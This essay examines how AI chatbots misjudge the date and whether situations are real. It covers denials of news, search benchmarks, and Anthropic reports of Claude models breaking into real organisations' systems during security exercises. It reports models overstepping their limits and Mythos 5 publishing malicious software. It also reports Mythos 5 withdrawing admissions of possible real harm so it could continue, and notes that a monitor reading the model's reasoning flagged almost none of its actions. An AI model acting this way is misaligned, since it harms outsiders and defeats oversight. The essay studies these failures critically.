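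The model's initial estimate of the date also affects how it should treat the articles. Suppose a user is ten times as likely to produce articles dated 2025 if it really is 2025 as if it isn't. The articles count together as one piece of evidence here, because a user who would fake one could fake them all. By Bayes' rule, a model that initially gives 2025 a 5% chance should raise this to only 34%, so it would still suspect a trick. A model that starts at 99% should end at 99.9%. Gemini's suspicion of Karpathy's articles could therefore have followed logically from a bad estimate of the date.

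Doubting a picture can be reasonable even when the event it shows is real. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and pictures of him under guard at an airfield spread online. A European Broadcasting Union fact check, *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, traced some of them to Google's AI tools. A model that receives one of these pictures should doubt it, but shouldn't conclude that Maduro wasn't captured.

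### "That didn't happen"

Some chatbots denied the capture without seeing any picture. The magazine Wired asked several about it within hours of the raid, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The training data for that version ended in September 2024. Perplexity, a search service that advertises up-to-date sources, also denied it and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation.

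Wired called these answers expected behaviour for models with old training data. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) disagrees. CJR's researchers put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames the automatic system that decides which questions need a search. CJR's test can't rule out that ChatGPT searched on 3 January and found nothing, but that seems unlikely for such a big story. Perplexity told Wired that its software had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which may have led it to use less computation on the answer.

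In the Karpathy episode, the model rejected evidence in its context. Here the context contained no report of the capture, only a question that assumed it. A model shouldn't accept every premise in a question, but training data that ends in 2024 can't show that something didn't happen in 2026. At most, it can suggest that such events are rare. ChatGPT should have searched or said that it didn't know.

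Chatbots do much better when search works. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions generated from each day's BBC reporting in six languages. Four of the six, including both Gemini 3 models, got more than 90% right, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

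Models in the Gemini 3 family, one of which had argued with Karpathy about the year, could answer questions about news from the past day when the researchers stated the date in each question and turned search on. Without search, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%. Guessing among the five options would give about 20%, so the models could evidently rule out many wrong answers from general knowledge.

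The headline scores somewhat overstate the chatbots' accuracy. Accuracy was about 16 to 17% lower on average when the chatbots answered without multiple-choice options, and BBC pages are unusually easy to find. In Hindi, accuracy was only 79%, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Still, over 70% of errors came from failing to retrieve the right page. When a chatbot did find the right page, it nearly always answered correctly, so priors rarely seem to have overridden the news reports.

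Suzgun and colleagues also altered facts in the questions, as a user might by misremembering a story. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on the accurate questions scored 19% to 70% on the altered ones, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Accepting every question's premise, which would have worked in the Maduro case, would therefore have failed here. Detecting the false premise didn't always lead to the right answer either. The model that detected the most false premises, 80%, came second in accuracy to one that detected 59% but was better at finding the right answer.

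### Searching for what the model already suspects

Search can also go wrong if a model looks only for what it expects to find. Fan and colleagues studied this in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) using BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions meant to require long web searches. They first gave each model four attempts per question without search tools. MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, got at least one attempt right on 44.5% of the questions.

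They then followed the models' searches through a fixed collection of documents. In more than half of the queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the four models they examined used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

Searching for one's own guess can be reasonable, since an investigation needs a hypothesis to test. But when a search failed, the models often rephrased the same query, which suggests that they were slow to abandon a guess.

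In another test, Fan and colleagues removed every document that supported the right answer. Average success fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when the models had no search tool. The researchers attribute this to the models' dependence on prior knowledge. However, a model that relied only on its memory would have scored about 26%. It seems that memory largely determined where the models searched, but that they often dropped a correct remembered answer when the search didn't confirm it. Some may have declined to answer, which would count as a failure.

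The researchers wrote 335 new questions to reduce the advantage of memory. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days, and the researchers excluded world-famous events. One question asks the solver to identify a software flaw disclosed in 2026, then find the year of an older flaw of the same type with a severity score 0.7 points higher.

Without search, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People who could only search the web solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so the new set wasn't harder for them. A good part of the models' BrowseComp scores therefore probably came from memory. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the eleven but came sixth on the new questions.

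The BBC questions were easier partly because one article usually contained the answer. When a search takes many steps, a wrong expectation can lead the model to the wrong pages long before it has to decide whether to trust a page or its memory.

### Told that nothing was real

The most serious failures came from models that wrongly concluded they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The report called their belief that the systems were simulated "arguably" reasonable.

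Anthropic revised that judgment in September, in an assessment that added a fourth incident. The company concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository while repeatedly describing the internet as simulated.

The prompts partly explain this. Staged exercises often include realistic details, so a model that has been told it is in one shouldn't conclude otherwise just because a target looks real. But the prompts didn't affect every model in the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the company had agreed to take part. An early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, though it also treated outsiders' systems as part of the exercise.

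Training may also have contributed. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards concluding that a situation is simulated when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by reasoning, correctly, that a website or application was simulated. The behaviour became less common as training continued, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

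An outdated sense of the date made things worse. According to the July report, Mythos 5 took the year 2026 on the systems it reached as proof that they were staged. In one of Anthropic's later tests, a model saw that the date was August 2026 and reasoned that certificates from the real internet would be dated 2025. Gemini made the same mistake, but here the mistake helped a model justify harmful actions.

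There is better evidence that training matters in general. Anthropic trained one copy of a partly trained Mythos 5 on a wider range of tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1.

The prompt and the model's training stayed the same throughout the incident, so they can't fully explain why Mythos 5's answers changed. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By action 250 of about 1,880, the figure was around 15%, even though the model had gathered more evidence that the internet was real. The model may have treated its own earlier statements as evidence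 for later ones, much as an earlier answer helped models resist a false claim in *Three Regimes*.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In the first, the researchers showed each result from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly made that judgment about the results of only 1% of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model often ignored it. In the second experiment, a reminder of which systems were in scope made the model stop in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own activity followed it.

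Rerunning the exercises without the sentence about a simulation would help separate the effect of that sentence from the effect of training. Rerunning them with the true date explained in the prompt would test how much the wrong year contributed.

### How sure a model needs to be before it acts

A model that is probably in a simulation may still have good reason to stop. The break-even rule for answering questions, k / (1 + k), also applies to actions, where k is the harm from acting if the system is real, divided by the benefit from acting if it is simulated. If the harm would be 1,000 times the benefit, the model should act only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the system is simulated, which allows about a 0.1% chance that it is real. During the incident, the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was carrying on, it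 lowered its estimate to 1 to 2% or less. Even 1% is ten times the 0.1% limit in this example. Its next step was only to register an account, but the account was part of a plan to publish malicious software.

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation. It also supports the advice in Claude's constitution to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal. A model that treats a simulation as real may lose some points in an exercise, but the opposite mistake can harm people who never agreed to take part.

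High stakes should change what a model does without changing how likely it thinks something is. Mythos 5 instead tended to adjust its beliefs to suit its plan. When it had admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

### When to check

A model can often check before deciding. If a check would settle the question, it is worth making whenever its drawbacks are smaller than the expected loss from the best immediate choice.

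Suppose someone asks a chatbot who the president of a country is, and the chatbot's training data ended 15 months ago. If presidents leave office at a constant rate and serve six years on average, there is about a 19% chance that the office has changed hands since then, however clearly the model remembers the name. If a wrong answer is 100 times as bad for the user as waiting for a search, then answering from memory is on average 19 times as bad as searching, so the chatbot should search. It needn't search for the capital of France, which hardly ever changes. Systems that decide when to search could estimate this risk from how quickly a fact changes and how old the training data are.

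A check is useful only if its result could change the model's conclusion. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet it had reached was real. It decided that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and in 75% of reruns it concluded that it was in a simulation. A perfect replica would give the same results as the real internet, so no test from inside could rule it out. Instead of running more such tests, the model should either stop because of the stakes or ask someone outside.

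The second opinion also has to be independent of the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested whether another model, acting as a monitor, would have caught Mythos 5. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat the activity as allowed. When it could see only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

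A model also needs a way to end a task it can't complete. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up when its task became impossible, but the command didn't work, and the model tried seven more times while continuing to search for a target. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline.
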